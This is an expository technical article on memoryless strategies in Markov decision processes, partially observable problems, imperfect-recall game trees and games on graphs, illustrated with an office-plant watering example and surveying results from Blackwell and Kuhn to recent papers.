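# Memoryless strategies in sequential decisions and games

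## What is a memoryless strategy?

A memoryless strategy is a rule for acting over several rounds in which each move depends only on what the player sees at that moment. Earlier events affect the move only through their effect on what the player sees now. Control theorists, economists and computer scientists study such strategies under different names, and a strategy called "stationary", "reactive" or "positional" is usually memoryless. Memoryless strategies are easy to store and carry out, and *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) gives these reasons, along with predictable behaviour, for working with them. However, they treat situations that look alike in the same way, even when a player who remembered the past could tell them apart.

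### An office plant

Suppose an office keeps a plant, and each morning somebody decides whether to water it. The roots are dry, moist or soaked. Watering makes them one step wetter by the next morning, up to soaked, and not watering makes them one step drier, down to dry. Nobody can see the roots, only the leaves, which stand upright when the roots are moist and droop when the roots are either dry or soaked.

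The condition of the roots is the *state*, and the appearance of the leaves is the *observation*. Watering and waiting are the *moves*. The *history* on Wednesday morning consists of Monday's leaves and move, Tuesday's leaves and move, and Wednesday's leaves. The *payoff* is one point for each morning the plant stands upright. Moist roots turn dry or soaked overnight whatever the caretaker does, so no caretaker, however well informed, can average more than half a point a day in the long run.

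Points arrive daily, so the player needs a way to combine them. The *average* payoff is the mean number of points per round over a long run. In the *discounted* payoff, each round's points are weighted by γ times the previous round's weight, where γ is between 0 and 1, so earlier points count more. Suppose the roots start moist and the caretaker waters only when the plant droops. The roots then alternate between moist and dry, the points run 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the average is 1/2. With γ = 0.9, the discounted payoff is about 0.53, after the customary scaling by 1 − γ, which makes a point every day worth exactly 1. If the roots start dry, the average is still 1/2 but the discounted payoff falls to about 0.47.

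Some problems also have a fixed last round. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025) explain in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* that the right balance between points now and points later in these problems depends on how many rounds remain. A memoryless player cannot take this into account unless it can see that number. Under discounting, the balance is the same in every round.

### The formal definition

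A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of moves, a reward r(s, a) for making move a in state s, and a probability α(s′ | s, a) that state s′ comes next. The player sees the state in an MDP, but in a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the player sees only an observation o, which occurs with probability β(o | s) in state s. In *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, Anderson and Montúfar (2026) treat an MDP as a POMDP in which each state produces its own unique observation. A memoryless strategy assigns each observation o a probability distribution π(a | o) over moves.

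The player acts on observations while the world runs on states, so the payoff depends on the behaviour that the table induces in each state:

τ(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) β(o | s)

In the plant example, this formula means that the probability of watering must be the same for dry roots as for soaked ones. Someone who sees only the leaves can therefore choose only two probabilities freely, rather than the three available to someone who could see the roots.

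In *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, Müller and Montúfar (2021) write the payoff as the sum of r(s, a) η(s, a) over all states and moves, where η(s, a) is the *state-action frequency*, the long-run or discounted share of time that the player spends in state s making move a. If the roots start moist, the caretaker who waters only a drooping plant spends half the days waiting while the roots are moist and half watering dry roots.

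### Deterministic and random rules

A *deterministic* memoryless strategy assigns a single move to each observation. With two observations and two moves, there are four such strategies, and each fails from at least one starting condition. Always watering keeps the roots soaked, and never watering keeps them dry. Watering only when the plant droops works well if the roots start dry, but if they start soaked, the leaves droop, so the caretaker waters every day and the leaves never recover. Watering only when the plant is upright lets soaked roots recover but leaves dry roots dry.

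A *random* memoryless strategy can assign a probability to each move. For example, the caretaker could wait whenever the plant is upright and water it with probability 0.9 when it droops. Soaked roots then eventually get a dry day, after which they move between moist and dry. Each moist morning is followed by a dry spell of 1/0.9 mornings on average, so the plant is upright on about 47% of mornings in the long run, from any start. No deterministic memoryless strategy comes close to that from both dry and soaked roots.

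### Clocks and small memories

A *clock strategy* may use the round number as well as the present observation. A simple clock strategy solves the plant problem by watering on odd days and waiting on even days, without looking at the leaves. Whatever the starting state, the roots are soon moist every second morning.

Authors disagree about whether a clock counts as memory. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, rule out strategies that change over time because the player would have to remember how much time had passed. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, class a step counter as a special kind of infinite memory, since the count has no upper limit. Hansen and colleagues don't count the stage number as memory, and describe clock strategies as having a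 single memory state, "effectively, strategies without memory". The difference is only one of terminology, but it makes the terms easy to misread. A "Markov strategy" is a clock strategy in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* and in *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022), while Müller and Montúfar use "Markov" as a synonym for memoryless. The "memoryless" policies of van Zuijlen and Antunes may change from round to round, so they are clock strategies too. In what follows, "memoryless" means without a clock.

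A *finite-memory strategy* gives the player a memory with a fixed number of states. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (2010) describes a deterministic finite-memory strategy by an initial memory state, a rule that updates the memory after each observation, and a rule that picks a move from the present observation and the memory. A memoryless strategy has only one memory state. Two are enough for the plant, because the caretaker can remember yesterday's move, wait whenever the plant is upright, and do the opposite of yesterday's move whenever it droops. On the first morning, the caretaker acts as if yesterday had been a waiting day. If the roots start soaked, the first watering fails, the caretaker waits on the second day, and the plant is upright on the third.

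A player who remembers the whole history can also use it to work out how likely each state is. Suppose a drooping plant is equally likely to be dry or soaked. The caretaker waters it, and it still droops the next morning. The roots must be soaked, because dry ones would have become moist. Specialists call the probabilities worked out this way a *belief*.

### Counting the strategies

Allowing only memoryless strategies greatly reduces the number of strategies available, as we can see by counting the deterministic strategies for two possible observations, two possible moves and three rounds.

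| Kind of strategy | The move may depend on | Cases to settle | Number of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | the present observation | 2 | 2² = 4 |
| Clock | the round and the present observation | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2⁶ = 64 |
| Full recall | the whole sequence of observations | 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 | 2¹⁴ = 16,384 |

The 14 cases in the last row are the two possible sequences after one observation, the four after two and the eight after three. The player's own past moves add nothing, because a deterministic plan together with the observations already fixes what those moves were. (The office plant would never use some of the 14 cases, since it is never upright two days running. A less regular plant would use them all.)

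Over ten rounds, there are about a million clock strategies and 2²⁰⁴⁶ strategies with full recall, a number with 616 digits, but still only four memoryless ones. A random memoryless strategy here is a pair of probabilities, which can be drawn as a point in a square whose corners are the four deterministic strategies.

### Game trees and forgetting

Game theorists usually describe the same kind of situation with a tree. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version for a single player. Play starts at the root and follows one branch at each node until it reaches a leaf, where the player collects a payoff. At some nodes the player picks the branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. An *information set* is a group of the player's nodes that the player cannot tell apart. The same moves must be available at every node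 in the group, and a strategy must treat all the nodes in it alike.

A player may be unable to tell apart the nodes in an information set without having forgotten anything. On the first morning, the caretaker of a drooping plant cannot tell whether its roots are dry or soaked, because nobody has ever seen them. The player has forgotten something if they once had the knowledge that would distinguish the nodes. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) makes this precise by defining the player's *experience* at a node as the sequence of information sets the player has passed through and the moves made there. A problem has *perfect recall* if any two nodes in the same information set have the same experience. Otherwise, it has *imperfect recall*.

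A player may forget its own earlier moves or something it once observed. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) distinguishes these two cases from a third, *absentmindedness*, in which a single play can pass through the same information set more than once, so the player cannot tell whether it has been there before. The standard example is a driver who cannot distinguish one motorway exit from the next. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier recount in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) that Harold Kuhn's founding paper of 1953 excluded such cases by requiring that no two nodes in an information set lie on the same play. Piccione and Rubinstein later allowed them, and the study of memoryless play needs them.

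In a tree, a player can choose at random in two ways. A *mixed strategy* makes one random draw, before play begins, among complete deterministic plans. A *behaviour strategy* makes a new draw every time the player has to move, including on a second visit to the same information set. Kuhn's theorem shows that either kind can reproduce the other if the player has perfect recall, but the two are not equivalent for the forgetful caretaker. Suppose the caretaker tosses a fair coin once to decide between watering only a drooping plant and watering only an upright one. If the roots start soaked, the first plan earns nothing and the second earns an average of 1/2, so the expected average is 1/4. If the roots start dry, the two plans' results are swapped and the expected average is still 1/4. By comparison, the behaviour strategy that waters a drooping plant nine times in ten earned 0.47.

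### Translating between the two languages

Unrolling a POMDP turns it into a tree. Chance draws the first state and its observation, the player moves, chance draws the next state and observation, and so on until the last round. Each leaf carries the total points along its path. How one groups the nodes then determines what the player remembers.

Grouping nodes by their whole history gives the player perfect recall. A history includes the player's own moves, so two observations, two moves and three rounds give as many as 42 information sets (2 in the first round, 8 in the second and 32 in the third). Plans over these sets often differ only in what they prescribe after moves the player would never have made. Ignoring those differences leaves the 16,384 strategies in the table. Grouping nodes by round and observation instead gives the clock player, who has 6 information sets and has forgotten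 nearly everything but is never absentminded. As *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) explains, a player who knows how many moves have gone by can tell apart any two nodes on the same path.

For the memoryless player, we group nodes by observation alone, so each observation is one information set. This tree has two, and a random memoryless strategy is exactly a behaviour strategy on it. Whenever an observation can recur, the player is absentminded. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure the degree of absentmindedness by the largest number of nodes from one information set that a single play can visit. For the plant over three mornings, that number is 3, because a plant with soaked roots that is watered every morning droops every morning. In a problem that never ends, the number has no limit.

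Conversely, a one-player game tree becomes a POMDP if each node is treated as a state and each information set as an observation. The memoryless strategies of this POMDP are the behaviour strategies of the original game. A theorem about absentminded players is therefore often also a theorem about memoryless control, though researchers have been slow to carry results between the two fields. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes the parallel with POMDPs but leaves to future work whether results on memory from POMDPs and repeated games fit its framework.

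### One forgetful player or many agents

Human memory loss is only one reason to study such players, and perhaps not the main one. Piccione and Rubinstein describe J. R. Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the decision maker is an organisation. Its agents share the same interests and act on different occasions, each with fixed instructions that together form the strategy. Recall is imperfect because the agents cannot communicate, or because the organisation has to keep its instructions simple.

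In the office plant example, suppose a different employee looks after the plant each morning, nobody keeps a log, and a single card by the pot gives one instruction for a drooping plant and one for an upright plant. The office as a whole plays a memoryless strategy, even if every employee has an excellent memory. If the manager hands out a separate card for each day, the office plays a clock strategy. If the employees kept a logbook, the office would have perfect recall.

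Game theorists also use this equivalence in the opposite direction, to study real teams. Tewolde and colleagues describe a team with limited communication as one "meta-player" who faces a decision problem with imperfect recall, because the team has in effect forgotten whatever one member knows and the next does not. The analogy also explains why behaviour strategies are a natural way for such a player to randomise, since each employee can roll a die in the morning without consulting anyone. A mixed strategy requires all of them to act on the same coin toss. Tewolde and colleagues exclude mixed strategies from their 2024 paper because this kind of coordination would already be a form of memory.

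## When does a player lose nothing by looking only at the present?

Suppose the office buys a moisture meter, so that the caretaker can see whether the roots are dry, moist or soaked. The observation is now the full state, so the problem is an MDP, and the caretaker no longer needs memory to work out the condition of the roots. The caretaker could still use memory in other ways, such as making today's move depend on what happened last week, and it isn't obvious that this gains nothing.

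In a 1964 paper, the statistician David Blackwell reduced the question to a single choice. A player observes x and y, picks a move a, and receives an income that depends only on y and a. Blackwell showed that if x and y come from a known probability distribution, the player gains nothing by letting the move depend on x as well as y. For the caretaker, y is the present state of the roots and x is everything that happened earlier. Blackwell used this result to find good memoryless strategies for problems with a fixed number of rounds.

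### Copying any strategy with a clock

Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, proved something more general. Whatever a player does with its memory, some clock strategy has the same probability of being in each state and making each move in every round. (Their name for a clock strategy is "memoryless rule".)

Take any strategy, however complicated, and a known starting state. For each round t and state s, work out how likely a player using this strategy is to make move a, given that the state in round t is s:

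πₜ(a | s) = P(aₜ = a | sₜ = s)

This number averages over all the histories that lead to s in round t. The rule that plays a with probability πₜ(a | s) is a clock strategy, since it uses only the round and the state. If the original strategy never reaches s in round t, the clock strategy can play any move there.

The proof goes round by round:

1. In the first round, both strategies face the same state, and the clock strategy copies the original's probabilities for the first move. The two therefore agree.
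2. Suppose they agree in round t. The probability of state s′ in the next round is Σ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) α(s′ | s, a), summed over all states s and moves a. The first factor is the same for both strategies by assumption. The second depends only on the present state and move, so it is also the same. Hence both strategies reach s′ with the same probability.
3. Once in s′, the clock strategy makes each move with the original's average probability for that state and round. The two strategies therefore agree on states and moves in round t + 1 as well.

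The expected reward in round t is Σ r(s, a) P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), so it is the same for both strategies in every round. Their expected totals are therefore equal, whether or not later rewards count for less, and so are their long-run averages.

For example, suppose the roots are moist on Monday, and the caretaker tosses a coin to decide whether to water. On Tuesday the roots are soaked or dry, and the caretaker does whatever makes them moist again. On Wednesday the caretaker does the opposite of Monday's move. The chance of watering on Wednesday is therefore 1/2, so a caretaker following the matching clock strategy tosses a new coin that day. Under both strategies, the roots have a 1/2 chance of being dry on Thursday and a 1/2 chance of being soaked.

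The argument works only if the player can see the state. A caretaker who can see only the leaves can't use πₜ(a | s), because it may require different action probabilities for dry and soaked roots.

### From a clock to a single table

A clock strategy may need a new table of moves for each round. If the player discounts later rewards and there are finitely many states and moves, one deterministic table is enough for every round.

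To see why, let V(s) be the solution of this equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ α(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The equation has exactly one solution, which we can find by starting with any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each application shrinks the largest difference between two guesses to at most γ times what it was, so all guesses converge to that solution.

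For a player using any strategy, we can define the score after n rounds as the discounted reward collected so far plus γⁿ V(s), where s is the current state. Because V satisfies the equation, no move can raise the expected score, and a move that attains the maximum keeps it constant. The score starts at V of the first state. As n grows, γⁿ V(s) goes to zero, leaving only the discounted payoff. So no strategy, with or without memory, has an expected payoff greater than V of the first state, and a player who always picks a maximising move achieves exactly that. Since the maximising move depends only on the state, the player needs only a table listing one move for each state.

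For the plant with γ = 0.9, V is about 5.26 for moist roots and 4.74 for dry or soaked ones. Watering dry roots is worth 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74, and leaving them alone is worth 0.9 × 4.74 = 4.26. In the best table, the caretaker therefore waters dry roots, leaves soaked ones alone, and can do either with moist ones.

The best memoryless strategy can change with the discount factor. However, Blackwell showed that every finite MDP has one deterministic memoryless strategy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1, as Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille recount in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*. This strategy is also optimal for the long-run average.

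A player who sees the state may still want a clock for three common reasons. The simplest is a fixed last round, which makes V depend on how many rounds remain.

A memoryless player can also be at a disadvantage when the choice of moves is unlimited. Suppose that every day a player names a whole number n and dies with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the goal is to live forever. A memoryless player has the same positive chance of dying every day, so it dies eventually. A player with a clock can name 11 on the first day, 12 on the second and so on, which keeps the total risk below one in a thousand. *On the existence of good Markov strategies* (Hill, 1979) proved that near-optimal clock strategies exist in every gambling problem with finitely many states, including those where no memoryless strategy is any good. No strategy is exactly optimal in the number-naming problem, because the player could always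 have started with a higher number. This is consistent with a theorem in Blackwell's 1970 paper that a memoryless optimal strategy exists whenever any optimal strategy does.

Derman and Strauch considered a third case, where the player must also respect a limit on long-run frequencies. Suppose a caretaker can move a plant from the office to the garden but never back. The goal is to keep the plant outdoors as much as possible, but the expected share of days indoors must be at least half. With a clock, the caretaker can toss a coin on the first morning, move the plant if it lands heads, and otherwise never move it. Without a clock, the chance of moving the plant must be the same every morning it is indoors. If that chance is above zero, the plant eventually ends up in the garden, and its long-run share of days indoors is zero. The only memoryless strategy that respects the limit is therefore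 never to move the plant.

### Payoffs that are not sums

*Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) calls Derman and Strauch's result a lemma about "marginal distributions", meaning the probabilities in each round taken separately. The probabilities of whole paths can differ, as they do for the caretaker who tosses a coin on Monday:

| Roots on Tuesday and Thursday | Caretaker who remembers Monday | Matching clock strategy |
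|---|---|---|
| Dry, then soaked | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Soaked, then dry | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Dry both days | 0 | 1/4 |
| Soaked both days | 0 | 1/4 |

If the plant dies when its roots dry out twice in a week, the caretaker who remembers Monday never kills it, but the matching clock strategy kills it one week in four. Another clock strategy, watering every Monday and waiting every Wednesday, is just as safe as memory here. Memory becomes more valuable when the path also depends on luck, which a clock strategy can't take into account.

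Developers of language models often give a model several attempts at a coding or mathematics problem and count only the best one. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, study this payoff in an MDP that restarts after each attempt. In their first example, the player has two attempts and two moves. The safe move scores 1/2 but occasionally fails and scores 0. The risky move scores 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. If the safe move fails one time in ten, the possible plans compare as follows:

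| Plan | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| Risky both times | 0.4375 |
| Safe both times | 0.495 |
| One of each, fixed in advance | 0.5875 |
| Safe first, then risky only if the safe move worked | 0.6075 |

A player who already has half a point loses nothing by gambling on the second attempt. After a failure, a 90% chance of half a point is better than a 25% chance of a whole point. Only the last plan adjusts for this, and a clock strategy can't carry it out, even though it can depend on the attempt number.

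The advantage here is only about 3%, but it can be much larger. Poiani and colleagues consider K attempts in which the safe move scores 1/K with probability 1/K, and the risky move scores 1/2 with probability 1/K². A player with memory can make safe attempts until one succeeds and then switch to risky ones, since a second safe success would not improve the best score. A player with only a clock has to decide in advance how many attempts to make safe, and the best choice is about 69% of them. When K is large, the player with memory has an expected score of about 0.82/K, compared with about 0.65/K for the player with a clock. The ratio is at least 1.24 minus a term proportional to 1/K.

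However, Poiani and colleagues prove that the player needs to remember only the best result from earlier attempts and the running total of the current one, provided the player also knows the present state and their place in the sequence. They also show that neither number is enough alone. In their example, each attempt starts with a random bonus of 0 or 1, followed by a choice between a safe and a risky move. The player needs the running total to judge how well the current attempt is going, and the earlier best to judge how much they would lose by failing.

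If the payoff depends on the total reward in some way other than its average, we can build this kind of memory into the state by treating the pair (state, reward so far) as a new state. For instance, a player who needs to reach a target may want to gamble when behind and play safe when ahead. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the matching argument on such pairs, for a payoff based on a psychological theory in which people give too much weight to unlikely outcomes. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider family of payoffs. Under its conditions, for every strategy that uses the history, some clock strategy on the enlarged state does at least as well from every starting point. Whether we call the player memoryless depends on whether we count the reward so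 far as something it sees or remembers.

A clock is also enough for some payoffs that aren't sums of rewards. Pestien and Wang (1993), in *Finite-stage reward functions having the Markov adequacy property*, characterise the payoffs over a fixed number of rounds for which every strategy has a clock strategy with the same expected payoff. If there are at least three states and the payoff ignores the order in which the player visits them, the characterisation reduces to one condition that is easy to check.

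### Games on graphs

An opponent makes the problem harder. Derman and Strauch's argument assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and the player's move, but an opponent may remember the past and react to it.

Computer scientists often study this problem with two players, Max and Min, who move a token along the arrows of a finite graph. Each vertex belongs to one player, who decides where the token goes next from there. Both players can see the token, and play never ends. A memoryless strategy, which in this field is usually deterministic, picks one outgoing arrow for each of the player's vertices.

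In a *mean-payoff game*, each arrow carries a number. Max wants the long-run average of these numbers to be high, and Min wants it to be low. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, in *Positional Strategies for Mean Payoff Games* (1979), proved that every such game has a value v for which Max has a memoryless strategy that guarantees an average of at least v, and Min has one that guarantees at most v. These guarantees hold even against an opponent who remembers everything.

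Their proof compares the endless game with a short one. In the short game, the players take turns until the token returns to a vertex with the same player to move. The payoff is the average around the loop just completed. This game is finite, so we can find its value v by working backwards from the end. A player who can guarantee v in the short game can also guarantee it in the endless one, by following the same strategy and ignoring each loop once it is complete. When Max does this, every loop averages at least v. The number of moves outside complete loops has a fixed limit, so those moves hardly affect the long-run average. The same reasoning works for Min, so the two games have the same value.

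Finally, to remove the need for memory, Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski pick a vertex where a player has several arrows to choose from, and change the short game so that the first arrival there erases the record of earlier moves. They show that this doesn't affect the value. Earlier moves no longer matter after that first arrival, and a second arrival ends the game, so the player uses only one arrow from that vertex. We can delete the others and repeat the argument at other vertices until the player has no choices left.

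The result for the short game depends on its exact rules. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski give an example in which play stops at the first repeated vertex, no matter whose turn it is, and one player can secure at least 1/3 with memory but no more than 0 without it.

*Parity games* have a winner rather than a numerical payoff. Each vertex or arrow carries a whole number from a finite set, and one player wins if the largest number that comes up infinitely often is even. For example, we could label a printer's states 1 when jobs are waiting and 2 when the queue is empty. The player who wants an even number wins exactly when the queue is empty infinitely often. Memoryless strategies are enough for both players in parity games too. Björklund, Sandberg and Vorobyov (2004), in *Memoryless determinacy of parity and mean payoff games*, prove this and the mean-payoff result by the same direct method. Randour,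 in *Games where you can play optimally with finite memory*, gives a longer list of goals that need no memory, including reaching a target and staying within a safe region.

### What these goals have in common

Gimbert and Zielonka (2005), in *Games where you can play optimally without any memory*, label each arrow of a finite graph with a colour, which may be a number. Max ranks all infinite sequences of colours, and Min has the opposite ranking. The paper shows that both players can play optimally without memory on every such graph exactly when both rankings are *monotone* and *selective*.

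A ranking is monotone if, whenever one set of possible futures is strictly better than another after some past, it is at least as good after every other past. Gimbert and Zielonka give a non-monotone example in which the payoff is the highest running average that the player ever reaches. Suppose Max can choose between the futures 2, 0, 0, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, 1, …. After four zeros, the second future is better because its running average approaches 1, while the first gives a payoff of only 2/5. After four ones, the first future is better because it gives a payoff of 6/5, while the second gives only 1. If both pasts lead to the same vertex, a memoryless player must make the same choice after each, and so chooses the worse future after one of them.

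A ranking is selective if the player gains nothing by mixing different choices at the same vertex. Suppose two routes from a vertex return to it and a third leaves for good. Under a selective ranking, no mixture of the three is better than the best of repeating the first forever, repeating the second forever, and taking the third at once. The goal of seeing both 0 and 1 infinitely often does not meet this condition, because a player at a vertex with a 0-loop and a 1-loop has to keep using both.

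These examples show that the conditions are necessary. To prove that they are also sufficient, Gimbert and Zielonka take a vertex where Max has a choice and split its arrows into two groups. Removing either group leaves a smaller game, in which we can assume that both players have optimal memoryless strategies. Because Max's ranking is monotone, one group is at least as good as the other whatever the past, and because it is selective, Max can't gain by alternating between them. Max can therefore use only the better group. Min needs one bit of memory here, to record which group Max used last, but repeating the argument with the players' roles swapped gives Min a memoryless strategy too.

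The conditions are awkward to check directly, but they imply that if each player can play optimally without memory on every finite graph where that player owns all the vertices, then both can do so on every finite graph they share. Researchers call this a *one-to-two-player lift*.

This saves a lot of work in mean-payoff games. A single player who wants a high average can take the shortest route to the reachable loop with the highest average and stay on it forever. No other path does better, since any long path consists of simple loops plus a few leftover arrows. This strategy is memoryless, and a single player who wants a low average can do the same with the loop that has the lowest average. The lift then gives Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem for two players.

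According to Bouyer, Oualhadj and Randour (2021), Gimbert and Zielonka also proved a version of the lift for games with chance moves, in an unpublished paper. In *Pure Stationary Optimal Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, Gimbert looks for a property that would explain why a single player in a finite MDP can play optimally without memory or randomness for so many different payoffs. One sufficient condition is that the payoff ignores any finite opening stretch and that interleaving two paths never gives a higher payoff than the better of the two.

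### The alternation game

Seeing the full state doesn't help if the goal depends on the order of moves and the state doesn't record that order. The smallest example has one player, Eve, and one vertex with two loops, a and b. Eve wins if, from some point on, she always alternates between a and b. *Positional Determinacy with Colored Vertices* (Berthon and Le Roux, 2026) uses this game as its running example.

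A deterministic memoryless strategy chooses the same loop every time, so the sequence is a, a, a, … or b, b, b, …, and Eve loses. Choosing at random doesn't help. If she picks a with probability p each time, two consecutive moves are the same with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2. With probability 1, she therefore repeats a loop infinitely often. A fair coin would be enough if Eve only had to use both loops infinitely often.

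With a clock, Eve can play a in odd rounds and b in even ones. One bit of memory is also enough, since she only has to remember her last move and play the other one.

Berthon and Le Roux point out that Eve wouldn't need even that bit if the colours were on the vertices. Suppose one vertex is coloured a and another b, and from each she can either stay or cross to the other. She wins by always crossing, which requires no memory because the token's position now shows the last colour. The same goal can thus require memory in one description of a game and not in another.

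### Which goals never need memory?

Berthon and Le Roux show exactly how far this advantage extends for goals that ignore any finite opening stretch and use finitely many colours. If the colours are on the vertices, both players can do without memory on all graphs, finite or infinite, exactly when the goal is a parity goal on *pairs* of consecutive colours. For the alternation game, we can give the pairs ab and ba the number 0 and the pairs aa and bb the number 1. The largest number that occurs infinitely often is then even exactly when the repeats eventually stop. It is also enough to check graphs with a single player, so the lift works here too.

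If the colours are on the arrows, fewer goals qualify. According to Berthon and Le Roux, Thomas Colcombet and Damian Niwiński showed in 2006 that only parity goals on single colours do.

The result about mean-payoff games applies only to finite graphs, so these results don't conflict with it. Ohlmann (2023), in *Positionality of mean-payoff games on infinite graphs*, notes that it can fail on infinite graphs even when every vertex has only two outgoing arrows. Suppose that in an endless row of vertices, vertex n has a loop worth 1 − 1/n and an arrow worth 0 to the next vertex. A memoryless player either stays at some vertex forever and averages less than 1, or keeps moving and averages 0. A player who goes round each vertex n's loop n times before moving on gets an average that approaches 1.

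So far, both players have had to manage without memory. An engineer designing a controller may need only the weaker requirement that one player can do so, since the opponent stands for the environment and nobody has to build its strategy. For example, if Eve wins whenever at least one of two colours stops appearing, she never needs memory. Her opponent wants both colours to appear forever and may need memory to keep switching between them.

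Casares and Ohlmann (2026), in *Positional ω-regular languages*, settle this one-sided question for *ω-regular* goals, those that a finite automaton can check by reading the infinite sequence of colours. They describe the structure of the automata whose goals Eve can achieve without memory whenever she can achieve them at all. This gives a test that runs in polynomial time in the size of the automaton. An earlier method by Eryk Kopczyński checked all games up to a certain size in which memoryless play might fail, and its running time grew faster than exponentially. Casares and Ohlmann also prove a one-sided lift. If Eve needs no memory for an ω-regular goal on finite graphs where she owns every vertex, she needs none on any graph, even an infinite one with an opponent.

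All these results on graphs assume that the players take turns. *Sub-game optimal strategies in concurrent games with prefix-independent objectives* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2023) reports that when players move simultaneously, there are parity and mean-payoff games in which a player with unlimited memory wins with probability 1, but no finite-memory strategy guarantees any positive chance of winning.

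## What behaviour can a memoryless player produce?

When observations hide part of the state, a memoryless player can't copy everything a player with memory can do. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, set payoffs aside and call two strategies *outcome-equivalent* if they lead to the same probability distribution over plays, whatever the opponent does. They prove that this happens exactly when the two strategies prescribe the same probabilities after every history that can occur under one of them. A memoryless strategy can therefore copy a strategy with memory only if the strategy with memory prescribes the same probabilities after any two histories that can occur under it and end in the same observation.

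Suppose the caretaker waters on odd days and waits on even days. If the roots start dry, the plant droops on every odd morning and stands upright on every even one, so watering only a drooping plant leads to the same play. If the roots start moist, watering only an upright plant has the same result. If the roots start soaked, the plant droops on both of the first two mornings, but the caretaker waters on the first and waits on the second. No deterministic memoryless rule can do that, and a random one does it only some of the time.

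### Kuhn's theorem

Kuhn proved in 1953 that mixed strategies (one random choice before play) and behaviour strategies (a new random choice at every move) are equivalent for a player with perfect recall. For every mixed strategy, such a player has a behaviour strategy that reaches each node of the tree with the same probability, and vice versa.

The proof turns a mixed strategy into a behaviour strategy as follows:

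1. Give each node x a weight w(x), the total probability of the plans in the mixture that make all of the player's own moves on the way to x. The root has weight 1.
2. Under perfect recall, the player has made the same moves at the same information sets before every node in an information set. All these nodes therefore have the same weight.
3. At a node x, let the behaviour strategy make move a with probability w(xa)/w(x), where xa is the node that follows. By step 2, this probability is the same throughout the information set, so the player can carry it out. If w(x) is zero, any move will do.
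4. Multiply these probabilities along a path. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves the weight of the final node. Chance and the other players contribute the same factors as before, so every node keeps its probability.

For example, suppose a player chooses L or R twice, and its mixed strategy is to play LL or RR with probability 1/2 each. In the matching behaviour strategy, the player tosses a fair coin to choose the first move and then repeats that move. The player must remember its first move to do this, because it no longer draws both moves at once.

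A player can turn a behaviour strategy into a mixed one by making all its draws in advance, one for each information set, and writing down the results as a plan. This requires only that no play visits an information set twice, because the plan holds just one result for each. The player doesn't need perfect recall.

Kuhn also proved a converse, that if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, the player must have perfect recall. Foo and Schipper (2025) point out in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that most textbooks omit this converse. Heymann and colleagues prove both directions for games where a player may choose from a continuous range of moves.

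Foo and Schipper study players who may be unaware of some possible moves. These players can have perfect recall and still hold false beliefs about the past, because they may have to invent an explanation for how they got where they are. Kuhn's theorem then needs an extra condition that rules out such inventions. Even with that condition, the converse can fail unless the player's awareness stays constant along each path of play.

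### Forgetting the first move

*Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013) shows by examples that without perfect recall, the equivalence between mixed and behaviour strategies can fail in both directions. In the simplest failure, a player chooses L or R twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. The player still knows which of the two choices it is making, so giving it a clock wouldn't help.

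A behaviour strategy here consists of two numbers, the probability p of L the first time and the probability q of L the second time. The four possible sequences have these probabilities:

| Sequence | Behaviour strategy | "LL or RR, half each" |
|---|---|---|
| LL | pq | 1/2 |
| LR | p(1 − q) | 0 |
| RL | (1 − p)q | 0 |
| RR | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 1/2 |

To rule out LR, the player needs p = 0 or q = 1. But p = 0 also rules out LL, and q = 1 rules out RR, so no behaviour strategy can copy the mixed strategy in the last column. The player can choose the probability of L at each move, but it can't make the second move depend on the first.

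*Solution for problem set 10*, a set of worked answers for a game theory course, analyses a version with an opponent. The player chooses L or R, then the opponent chooses without having seen this, and then the player chooses again after forgetting its first choice. The player wins a point if all three choices match. The mixed strategy "LL or RR, half each" wins half the time whatever the opponent does. If the player uses a behaviour strategy and the opponent chooses L with probability t, the player's expected payoff is

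pqt + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − t)

An opponent who knows p and q can reduce this to the smaller of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q). Their product is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. If we think of the player as two employees who can't talk to each other during the game, they can guarantee twice as much by sharing the result of one coin toss beforehand as by each tossing their own coin.

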